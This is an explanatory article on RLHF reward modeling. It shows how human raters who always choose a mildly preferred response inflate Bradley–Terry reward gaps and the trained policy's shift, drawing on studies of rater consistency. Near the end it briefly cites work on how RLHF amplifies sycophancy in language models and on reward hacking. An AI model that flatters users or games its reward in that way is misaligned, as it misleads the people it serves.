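# Always choosing the favored response: how raters can exaggerate preference strength in Bradley–Terry reward training

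## From pairwise choices to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers, most often choices between two answers to the same question. Suppose a rater mildly prefers answers of kind A to answers of kind B. Over ten comparisons, the rater might waver and choose A about seven times, or might choose A all ten times. Standard training turns the ten-out-of-ten record into a much stronger preference for A, although the rater's preference is equally mild in both cases.

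*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. A *prompt* is the text a user sends, a *response* is a complete answer to it, and a *rater* is a person who compares responses. The *reward model* is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The *policy* is the language model that the developers are training, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

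A preference dataset is usually a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the one they rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that some datasets hold full rankings or numerical ratings, but that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple. A triple shows which response the rater preferred, but not how strongly.

### The Bradley–Terry model

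To get rewards out of such triples, developers need a rule that connects the two, and the most common one is the Bradley–Terry model. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his own interest to taste tests and similar experiments, where no natural measuring scale exists and a judge can handle only a few samples at a time. Ernst Zermelo had reached the same formula in 1928 while working on chess, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. For two responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it is

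P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It equals 0.5 when the rewards are equal and climbs towards 1 as A's reward pulls ahead.

Choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so rewards of 3 and 2 give the same probability as rewards of 103 and 102. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the choice probabilities or the best policy. Multiplying the rewards does change the probabilities. If every reward doubles, A's probability of winning a pair rises from 0.7 to 0.84. The zero point of the reward scale is therefore arbitrary, but its unit is fixed, because a difference of one unit always means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

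Fitting the reward model is a form of logistic regression in which the input is the difference between two rewards. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

It is large when the reward model scores the rejected response higher and near zero when the chosen response is far ahead. Take a single pair that raters have compared many times, with A winning a share w of the comparisons, and write g for the fitted gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is then −w ln σ(g) − (1 − w) ln(1 − σ(g)). Its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − w, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = w. Solving for g gives

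g = ln(w / (1 − w)),

the log-odds, or *logit*, of A's win rate. One can also see this as a balance of pushes. With A winning seven of ten comparisons and g at 0.85, each win for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.3 and each loss pushes it down with a force of 0.7, and seven times 0.3 equals three times 0.7.

Four win rates show how the conversion behaves:

| Share of comparisons that A wins | Odds for A | Reward gap g |
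|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.22 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The reward gap grows faster as the choice rate approaches 1. Raising the rate from 0.55 to 0.70 adds 0.65 to the gap, while the smaller increase from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40. No finite gap produces a rate of exactly 1.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response in real preference data is typically compared with only one other response, once. The win rate for a single pair is then either 0 or 1, and the fit works only because the reward model computes rewards from features of the text, so similar responses get similar rewards. Ten different pairs in which A is more formal and B more casual affect the fit roughly as much as one pair compared ten times. The one-pair calculation idealizes this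 to make the arithmetic easier to see.

### Why a frequency can stand for a strength

The formula gives a number for any win rate, but we need a further argument to treat that number as a measure of how *strongly* someone prefers A. The usual argument is the random-utility account, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. In this account, a rater has a fixed value for each response but perceives that value plus a random error each time they look at it. They choose whichever response has the higher perceived value at that moment.

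Let d be the difference between the rater's true values for A and B. The rater chooses A whenever d plus the difference between the two errors is above zero. If the errors are independent and each follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, then their difference follows the logistic distribution and the probability of choosing A is exactly σ(d). Lecture slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, derive the logit model of choice this way. Hamilton and colleagues give a rationale for the Gumbel, taken from work of 1967. If a sensation is the *largest* of very many small stimuli, its distribution tends in many ordinary cases to the Gumbel, whereas if it is their average, it tends to the normal. Normal errors give Thurstone's own model. In practice it matters little which distribution is used, and Bradley cites a comparison on typewriter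 carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results.

Under this model, how often a rater chooses A reflects how strongly they prefer it, because errors overturn weak preferences more often than strong ones. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the errors reverse a preference of d = 0.85 three times in ten and a preference of d = 4.60 once in a hundred. Without errors, the rater would choose A every time whether d was 0.1 or 10, and no number of comparisons could tell the two apart. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe this errorless rater as the ideal case and introduce the Bradley–Terry model because people's feedback is noisy or inconsistent.

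The value of d is therefore measured in units of the noise, so two people who like A equally well have different values of d if one is steady and the other erratic. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) objects that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference and not its extent. That is true of the formula alone. The best reply is that extent can be measured relative to the noise. However, the probability determines the extent only if the errors have the assumed shape and the same spread for every pair, and a dataset of single choices gives little means of checking that.

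When people compare the same few items repeatedly, part of the assumption can be tested, because the gaps must add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a third response C 70% of the time, each gap is about 0.85, so the gap between A and C must be about 1.7 and A must beat C 84% of the time. Bradley tested for this additivity using 372 judgments from a taste test of four versions of one product. The test statistic for misfit was 2.02 on two degrees of freedom, well within what chance produces, and he reports that in his experience with food and consumer tests the model usually fits. This supports the additive scale for tastes, but it does not show that the errors come from wavering within each taster, since disagreement between tasters can produce the same pattern.

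Work on language models has placed the noise both within individual annotators and in the selection of annotators. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), each annotator has their own reward function, and each answer is a random draw from the Bradley–Terry probabilities that this function implies. Sun and colleagues instead have each annotator choose deterministically according to a personal bias, so the randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair. If the differences between those biases follow the logistic distribution, the pooled choices obey the Bradley–Terry formula. Individual noise gives that result only when the annotators share the same reward gaps. Otherwise the pooled rates are averages of different Bradley–Terry probabilities, and once the data cover three or more responses, there may be no single set of rewards that reproduces them all. If one person with a mild preference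 saw the same pair ten times, individual noise would produce mixed answers, while a fixed bias would produce ten identical ones. The notation below follows the individual-noise version, leaving open for now whether real raters behave that way.

### From the reward to the policy

Once the reward model is fitted, the developers train the policy to write responses with high reward. The standard objective, as Rafailov and colleagues set it out, is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and a *reference policy*, normally the instruction-following model from the first step. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

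This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response is set against another:

policy odds of A against B = reference odds of A against B × exp(g/β).

With β = 1 the multiplier equals the odds that raters chose A. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and A won 70% of the comparisons, the trained policy writes A 2.33 times as often as B. A smaller β makes the same reward gap g shift the policy further. With β = 0.5 the multiplier is the square of the odds, 5.44. With β = 0.1 it is their tenth power, nearly 4,800, and the policy almost never writes B. Reinforcement learning in practice only approximates this optimum, but the objective still favors a shift toward A whose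 size depends on g/β.

Under a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap therefore affects the trained policy. The gap sits in an exponent, so stretching it changes the policy even when the order of the responses stays the same. Some researchers play this down. Sun and colleagues, for example, argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, since its purpose is to identify the good ones. That is correct for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the top-scoring one, because stretching the scale doesn't change which response scores highest.

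Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Developers define a response's reward as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, and fit these rewards to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. The same win rates therefore imply the same reward gaps, but these gaps are now built into the policy's probabilities.

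### Many raters, one pool

Any sizeable dataset comes from many raters, and developers normally fit one reward function to all of their answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe annotators' data as "combined anonymously", meaning that the rater's identity affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) likens the result to a single imaginary user whose preferences are the average of everyone's. The paper proposes labeling each comparison with a rater number, and calls this a small extra requirement because whoever collected the data already had that information.

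Some datasets include information about preference strength. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has four annotations for each of 10,461 pairs, from a pool of 227 annotators, and marks each preference as clear or slight. More often, datasets include less of this information. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) partly used a dataset where most comparisons had only one labeler, so disagreement on those pairs could not be observed.

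Statisticians had long thought it worth recording which judge made each comparison. In Bradley and Terry's 1952 example, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten with the other. The pooled totals were nearly even, and only the separate records showed that this was because the judges disagreed.

To follow one rater's effect on the pool, let *d* be the gap between that rater's values for A and B, and *p* = σ(d) their honest choice rate, the share of times they would choose A if each answer were a draw from the model. Let *s* be the fraction of the pair's comparisons that come from them, which stays fixed whatever they answer, and *q* the average rate at which the other raters choose A. The pooled win rate is then

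w = (1 − s)q + s × (the rate at which this rater actually reports A),

and the fitted gap *g* is the logit of w. The rater's own d never enters the fit directly, only through the answers they give. Take a rater with p = 0.7, hence d = 0.85, who supplies a tenth of the comparisons (s = 0.1) while the others split evenly (q = 0.5). If they choose A seven times in ten, w is 0.52 and g is 0.08, and with β = 1 the trained policy's odds of A against B rise by about 8 percent.

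## What an honest answer is when a preference is graded

Annotation tasks usually ask raters only which response they prefer. In a typical task from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants read a conversation, looked at two AI responses side by side and selected the better one. This question is ordinal, because it concerns only the order of the two responses, but the Bradley–Terry fit treats the answers as cardinal, as evidence of how far apart the responses are.

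The rater with d = 0.85 values A more than B, so "A" is a correct answer to "which is better?" every time they are asked. But answering "A" ten times out of ten overstates how strong their preference is. Whether this is misreporting depends on what counts as an honest answer, and researchers have used two definitions.

### Honesty as sampling

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how raters can steer a policy by misreporting, and propose a rule based on medians to discourage it. In their model, each rater has their own reward function and receives a fixed list of comparisons. A truthful rater draws each label at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that their reward function implies. A strategic rater does the same, but with an invented reward function.

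Always choosing the favored response is the extreme case of this kind of misreport. A rater with a gap of 0.85 who answers as though it were 4.6 chooses A 99% of the time, and one who answers as though it were 6.9 does so 99.9% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that rewards are weighted sums of response features, so a rater who inflates one preference usually inflates others. Multiplying all the weights by five raises the choice rate on one pair from 0.70 to 0.99 and on another from 0.55 to 0.73.

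They could have defined misreporting label by label, by letting raters flip answers after drawing them, but decided against this because it would "blur the line between strategic manipulation and post hoc noise correction". Suppose the rater with p = 0.7 draws ten labels, gets three Bs, and changes them to As. On the random-utility account, those three Bs came from errors of perception, so the rater has corrected three mistakes. The corrected record is a better guide to which response the rater prefers and a worse guide to how strongly. Because the rater does prefer A, no single "A" is false, and only the rate of As can be.

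Annotation guidelines don't tell raters to randomize their answers, so defining an honest rater as one who answers at random makes more sense if the randomness arises on its own. In the random-utility account it does, and an honest rater reports the impression of the moment. An exaggerating rater overrides that impression with a settled view that answers of kind A are better. A conscientious rater might well do the same to be consistent.

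### Honesty as a fixed choice

Siththaranjan and colleagues start from *hidden context*, their term for information that affects a rater's answer but that the reward model never receives. Given that context, the rater always picks the response with the higher utility, and ties split evenly. If the only hidden context is who the rater is, each rater gives the same answer every time they see a pair, so a choice rate of 0.7 means that 70% of raters prefer A. The fixed personal biases in Sun and colleagues' derivation have the same consequence.

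Under this definition, a rater who prefers A answers honestly by always choosing A, and one who chose B three times out of ten would be giving three false answers. On a single pair, the only way to misreport is to choose the response one likes less. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can have a reason to misreport, because the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count. But if a rater's choices are fixed, any such misreport has to reverse the rater's true order on at least one pair. Raters can't overstate the strength of a preference, because their answers don't express strength.

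Neither paper presents its own reading as the only one. Siththaranjan and colleagues count passing errors of judgment as hidden context, along with things like the day of the week, so a rater whose context changes between sittings would give mixed answers. Sun and colleagues note that fixing the scores and making the comparison random gives the same formula. We can't choose between the two definitions on mathematical grounds, because both produce the same pooled choice rates.

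### Why one comparison per pair cannot settle it

Suppose a large group of raters chooses A 70% of the time. The table shows three ways this could happen and how often two answers to the same pair would match in each case, assuming that answers are independent apart from the rater's own leaning.

| How the 70% arises | Two different raters agree | One rater agrees with their own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
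| Every rater chooses A 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| 70% of raters always choose A, 30% always choose B | 58% | 100% |
| Three quarters of raters choose A 90% of the time, one quarter 10% of the time | 58% | 82% |

The 58% is 0.7² + 0.3², the chance that both answers are A plus the chance that both are B. Only the last column separates the three cases, and measuring it requires the same rater to see the same pair more than once. Labels from several raters give only the middle column, which is the same in every row, and a dataset with one label per pair gives neither column.

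Showing a rater similar pairs is a poor substitute for showing them the same pair again. A rater may choose the more formal response in seven of ten different pairs because they waver, or because the casual response was better in the other three. However, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same person seldom rates the same output twice in the more widely used preference datasets.

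### What raters do the second time

The most direct evidence comes from a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT, where only one response drew on personal information about them. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They favored the same response in 51 of the 75 (68%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it had been "slightly better".

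If raters sample, the match rate is p² + (1 − p)², so we can solve for p. The 58.6% rate for mild preferences gives p = 0.71, almost exactly that of the rater in the running example, and the 73.9% rate for strong preferences gives p = 0.85. The rate is lower for mild preferences, as the random-utility account predicts, and both rates are far below the 100% that fixed choices would produce.

These figures are tentative because the difference between the two groups is about 1.4 standard errors, which could be chance, and the comparisons come from only ten people. The participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counts as a mismatch but not a reversal. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. At that rate, about 13 of the 24 mismatches would be ties, and raters would have chosen the same response both times in roughly 82% of the remaining comparisons. That corresponds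 to p = 0.9, which still implies some wavering, but much less than the full mismatch count does.

As a rough comparison, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites 72.6% agreement between different raters in 2022 work on instruction-following, where screening had favored labelers who agreed with the researchers. If disagreement came mainly from people with different fixed views, raters should agree with themselves far more often than with each other. Self-agreement was 68%, so these figures show no such gap. But the tasks and screening differ, and the tie option lowers the 68% figure.

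*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured how often annotators agreed with each other and with themselves. They labeled techniques of social influence in the same material twice. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between annotators was 0.319 in the first round and 0.327 in the second. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442, and was higher for experts (0.514) than for non-experts (0.394). This matches the last row of the table, where people differ from each other and also from themselves. The task was classification, though, and some of the changes may be learning, since the annotators gained experience between rounds.

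### Ratings that move, and choices that people forget

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two larger datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is on the same scale. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find near-identical items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent when the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Since the pooled figure is only 20%, the people who supplied most of the pairs must have been more consistent.

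Some of these differences may be sensible, since similar items are not identical. In a cleaner subset of 281 cases, the two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing in different words. The annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

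PRISM also has exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of them, but they picked these because the scores had moved by 15 points or more, so we can't use them to estimate how often people waver. The researchers attributed 25 of the changes to *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no real view, and 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. One person scored the same greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

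Neither definition of honesty covers a rater who has no view, because there is then no gap d for the answers to reflect and no honest rate to depart from. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also cite the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that people hold many considerations on a subject and answer from whichever ones are salient at the time. That is close to honesty as sampling. But they object that the same choice rate can also come from something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses.

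They also found that inconsistent annotators tended to hold different opinions from consistent ones. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and leaving out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors favor neither response, so it can't represent this kind of noise. Part of the link may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The annotators also rated items one at a time. A person's scores for two responses can both drop by 30 points without changing which one they prefer, so unstable ratings don't prove unstable choices.

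In Wu's experiment, participants made actual choices between responses and then explained them. After some comparisons, the explanation page showed the response they had *rejected*, under a heading identifying it as their choice. The 50 participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. Wu takes this as evidence that people form their preferences while answering. Forgetting is a simpler explanation, because the page showed only one response and no label. Either way, people who don't recognize their own choice on the next page are unlikely to copy it from memory three days later, which makes the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* easier to trust as fresh judgments.

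### When consistency becomes a measure of quality

People who manage raters may prefer the fixed-choice definition for practical reasons. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose checking raters by giving them some comparisons twice and counting how often their answers match. They apply the sampling formula to the population, treating each label as a random draw from everyone's preferences, but they expect an attentive individual to repeat their own answer nearly every time. In their model, a careless rater's answers match half the time. If careful answers never change, a rater who is careful on a fraction η of the items matches at a rate of (1 + η)/2.

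The rater with p = 0.7 who samples honestly matches 58% of the time, so this formula gives η = 0.16. A manager would conclude that the rater had paid attention to about one item in six. A rater who always chooses A would get a perfect score. Liu and colleagues do include a term for careful raters who change their minds, but they expect it to be small, and for this rater it would have to be large. They also design bonus payments that depend on the measured quality. With these bonuses, a rater with mild preferences would earn more by answering the same way every time, even if they didn't care what the trained model does.

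*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that "slightly better" ratings had low consistency, so it kept only the "much better" ones for its reward model, which left 291 pairs. That is reasonable if the inconsistency is error, but if raters waver because their preference is mild, it removes the evidence that some preferences are mild.

### Whether choice rates track stated strength

Even if raters do waver, their choice rates could be a bad measure of how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of responses where raters would choose the same response nearly every time. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response contains dangerously wrong medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs the same large reward gap, although the medical error matters far more.

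To test the model against direct statements of preference strength, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to get one response instead of the other. The labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, which added roughly 6 to 10% to the time per pair. The researchers then used DPO to train one model on these amounts and another on the choices alone, and compared each model's implied reward gaps with held-out amounts. The squared error was 55.92% smaller for the model trained on amounts.

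Some of that advantage was to be expected, since only one model had trained on the kind of number it had to predict. The Bradley–Terry gaps are also in units of noise and the amounts in units of money, so part of the error comes from the units unless the researchers first put both on a common scale. They report that the amounts have a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic distribution, and count this against Bradley–Terry. But Bradley–Terry assumes logistic errors around each pair's own gap and assumes nothing about how the gaps are distributed across pairs, so this is an indirect test at best.

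Another of their experiments avoids the first of these problems. Labelers compared responses to three prompts, giving a choice and an amount for each. They also said which of two language models they preferred overall, where the models differed only on those prompts. Training on the amounts favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on the choices. In full training runs on the real data, the two methods favored the preferred response about equally often on held-out pairs (51.6% against 51.1%). The amounts helped more when the researchers weighted pairs by what labelers would pay (56.7% against 52.8%). All the amounts were hypothetical.

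These results show that preference strength exists and that a single choice per pair misses much of it. Nobody in the experiments repeated a choice, so the results don't show whether repeated choices would miss it too. Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem, that no method using only ordinal data can always find the preferred model, depends on each person always choosing the same way on a given pair. In their proof, two people agree on every pair but care about different prompts, so they produce identical data. If they chose less consistently when their preferences were weaker, and answered many times, their records would differ.

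### The working assumption

Here, a rater's honest rate of choosing the favored response is p = σ(d), as Kleine Buening and colleagues define it, and *exaggeration* means choosing that response every time although p is below 1. Limited evidence from repeated comparisons favors the honest rate over purely fixed choices, at least for mild preferences. It is also the only rate that lets the fit recover d from that rater's answers alone.

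A rater may exaggerate in this sense to influence the model, to pass a consistency check, or because they take "which is better?" literally. The motive doesn't affect the fit, and the word "exaggerate" here doesn't imply bad intent.

The assumption fits some raters badly. Someone who mildly prefers A and never wavers has no noise in their choices, so there is no unit in which to measure d. Describing their preference as about as strong as one that other people settle 70 to 30 would require comparing strengths between people, which choices alone can't support. The spelling mistake is different because a careful reader spots it every time. Their p is close to 1, so always choosing the clean response is no exaggeration, even if the mistake matters very little to them.

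## How a constant choice is read as a strong preference

The rater in the running example values A over B by d = 0.85 and would choose A seven times in ten if answering honestly. They supply a tenth of the comparisons, and the other raters split evenly between A and B. Suppose this rater starts choosing A every time, while the other raters answer as before and the developers fit the same loss to the same number of labels.

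### From the labels to the gap

Write x for the rate at which the rater reports A, so that x = p = 0.7 if they are honest and x = 1 if they exaggerate. As in the one-pair calculation, the slope of the loss is σ(g) minus the rate at which A wins, so the rater's own labels contribute σ(g) − x and the others' labels σ(g) − q. Weighting each group by its share of the labels, the slope of the whole loss is

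(1 − s)(σ(g) − q) + s(σ(g) − x).

Setting this to zero gives

σ(g) = (1 − s)q + sx = w, and so g = logit(w).

Because σ(g) always increases with g, the slope crosses zero only once, and this is the minimum.

With honest answers, w is 0.52 and g is 0.080, as before. The rater's labels push the gap up with a force of 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018, and the others' labels push it down with a force of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. When the rater starts always choosing the favored response, their upward push rises to 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048. The gap then grows until the two forces match again, at w = 0.55 and g = 0.201. The new gap is two and a half times the old one, although the rater's preference hasn't changed.

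The fit averages the raters' choice rates, then converts the average to a reward gap. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive the same formula for a pool in which every rater has an equal share. If the other raters in the example are truly indifferent, the average utility gap is 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, close to the honest fit of 0.080. The constant choice raises the fit to 0.201, as if the rater had a much stronger preference. For the average utility gap to reach that value, the rater's own gap would have to be 2.0, which corresponds to an honest choice rate of 88%.

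The comparison with an average depends on why the other raters split evenly. They might be indifferent, or a few might care a great deal about B while slightly more mildly prefer A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that two populations can have identical choice rates for a pair but different average utilities. The fitted gap depends only on w, so it is the same for both populations.

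### Answering from a stretched utility

Constant choice is the extreme case of answering from an invented reward function, the kind of misreport that Kleine Buening and colleagues study. Let the invented gap be λd, where λ is above 1. The rater's choice rate is then σ(λd), and their odds of choosing A are the honest odds raised to the power λ. For the rater in the example, the effect on the pooled fit is:

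| Stretch λ | Rater's choice rate σ(λd) | Pooled win rate w | Reward gap g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.700 | 0.520 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.534 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.543 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.549 | 0.195 |
| No limit (constant choice) | 1 | 0.550 | 0.201 |

Doubling the utility gap produces almost half of the total effect, and tripling it produces three quarters. A rater who occasionally chooses B therefore loses little of the effect.

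Researchers scale the reward gap in the same way to vary how noisy simulated raters are. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulated teachers choose at random when the multiplier is zero and become deterministic as it grows without limit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) divides the gap by a temperature instead. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so a simulated labeler who was right 90% of the time becomes right only 75% of the time.

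Because d is measured in units of noise, widening the gap has the same effect as reducing the noise. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that a choice between two options can't distinguish the two. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says that standard reward learning treats the multiplier λ as a fixed number describing how noisy human feedback is overall. With λ fixed at 1, the fit attributes a high choice rate entirely to the utilities.

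More answers from the same rater don't necessarily reveal exaggeration. If a rater stretches every preference by the same factor, for example by tripling every gap, the new gaps still add up, so the additivity test that Bradley applied to the taste data would not detect it. The answers would look the same as those of an honest rater with strong preferences.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, study the opposite error. In their model, raters sometimes see no real difference between two responses but have to choose one, so they pick at random. The paper proves that the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces the resulting label frequencies exactly, which makes preferences look weaker than they are. If the tie parameter in their model is 2, a rater with a gap of 0.85 in favor of A sees a tie in 29% of comparisons. Fitting that rater's labels alone gives a gap of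 0.76. If the rater instead chose A in every tie, the fitted gap would be 1.54. A rater can therefore considerably overstate a preference without ever choosing a response that looked worse to them at the time.

### Who has the most room to exaggerate

Replacing x = p with x = 1 raises the pooled win rate by s(1 − p). In the running example this is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The milder the preference, the larger the increase:

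| Honest choice rate p | Increase in w | Honest gap g | Gap g after constant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.201 |
| 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.201 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.201 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.197 | 0.201 |

By always choosing A, a rater who barely prefers it can multiply the gap by ten, while one who already chooses A 99% of the time can hardly change it. If both always choose A, their records are identical. The rater who barely prefers A can increase w the most, by close to half of their share of the comparisons.

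### Where the same shift moves the reward further

The increase s(1 − p) does not depend on what the other raters choose, but its effect on the reward gap does. If the others choose A 95% of the time, the rater's switch to constant choice still raises w by 0.03, from 0.925 to 0.955, but the gap rises by 0.54, from 2.51 to 3.06. When the others are evenly split, the gap rises by 0.12.

| Others' choice rate q | Honest gap g | Gap g after constant choice | Rise |
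|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.04 | −1.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.94 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 2.51 | 3.06 | 0.54 |

The slope of the logit explains the difference. Since g = ln w − ln(1 − w), its rate of change with respect to w is 1/w + 1/(1 − w), or

1 / (w(1 − w)).

The slope is 4 at w = 0.5 and about 18 at w = 0.94. Multiplying each by 0.03 gives rises of 0.12 and 0.53, close to the exact figures.

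The exaggerating rater raises the odds more when the other raters already favor A, because B has fewer wins to lose. When the others are evenly split, the exaggerating rater reduces B's share of wins from 48% to 45%, a loss of one sixteenth of its wins. When the others choose A 95% of the time, B's share falls from 7.5% to 4.5%, a loss of two fifths. The odds are A's wins divided by B's, so they rise by 13% in the first case and by 72% in the second. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in terms of losses. Bradley–Terry scores depend both on how often a response wins and on how large a score difference is needed to explain its rare losses. The paper constructs a case in which responses that agree with the user win almost every comparison with responses that don't, yet receive a lower average reward.

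A larger change in the reward does not always produce a larger change in the trained policy. With β = 1 and a reference policy that writes A and B equally often, the trained policy's share of A equals w, so it rises by three percentage points in every row of the table.

### Ten comparisons

The calculations so far treat x as a rate over very many labels. Over ten comparisons, the honest rater chooses A seven times on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. This rater chooses A all ten times in about one of every 35 runs, while the exaggerating rater does so in every run. One run of ten As is still weak evidence of exaggeration, because an honest rater with p = 0.95 would produce it 60% of the time.

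In a small pool, random variation can be larger than the effect of the exaggeration. Suppose the pair has 100 comparisons, ten of them from this rater. Even if everyone answers honestly, w varies by about 0.05 from one such sample to the next, and the fitted gap by about 0.2. Exaggeration adds 0.12 to the gap on average, so it would be hard to detect in a single sample. With 10,000 comparisons, the random variation in the gap falls to about 0.02, but the exaggeration still adds 0.12 as long as the rater supplies a tenth of the labels.

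### When pairs share responses and parameters

Exaggeration on one pair can also change what the reward model predicts for pairs that no one has compared. Suppose raters compare A with B and B with a third response C, but never A with C. The fitted gap between A and C is then the sum of the other two. With q = 0.95 and honest answers, A beats B 92.5% of the time. If C also beats B 92.5% of the time, A and C have equal rewards, and the model predicts that raters would choose each half the time. If one rater then exaggerates their preference for A over B, the observed rate for A against B rises by three points, and the predicted rate for A against C rises from 50% to 63%.

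Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that this kind of sensitivity can become arbitrarily large as choice rates approach 0 or 1. In their example, the choice rates in the training data are 0.99 for one pair and 0.02 for another. Two models learn 0.9999 and 0.9801 for the first pair, and the paper reports their predictions for a third pair as roughly 0.96 and 0.50. Its own formula gives 0.995 instead of 0.96, so the difference is a little larger than reported.

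The reward model's parameters connect pairs that have no response in common, so a rater who picks the more formal response in ten different pairs can have much the same effect as one who picks A ten times. Suppose the reward is a weight multiplied by how formal a response is, and A is one unit more formal than B. The weight then equals g, and two other responses that differ by two units of formality have a gap of 2g. The rater's constant choice raises that gap from 0.16 to 0.40 and the predicted choice rate for the more formal response from 54% to 60%, even though the rater never saw this pair. In this setting, s is best read as the rater's share of all comparisons between responses that differ in formality.

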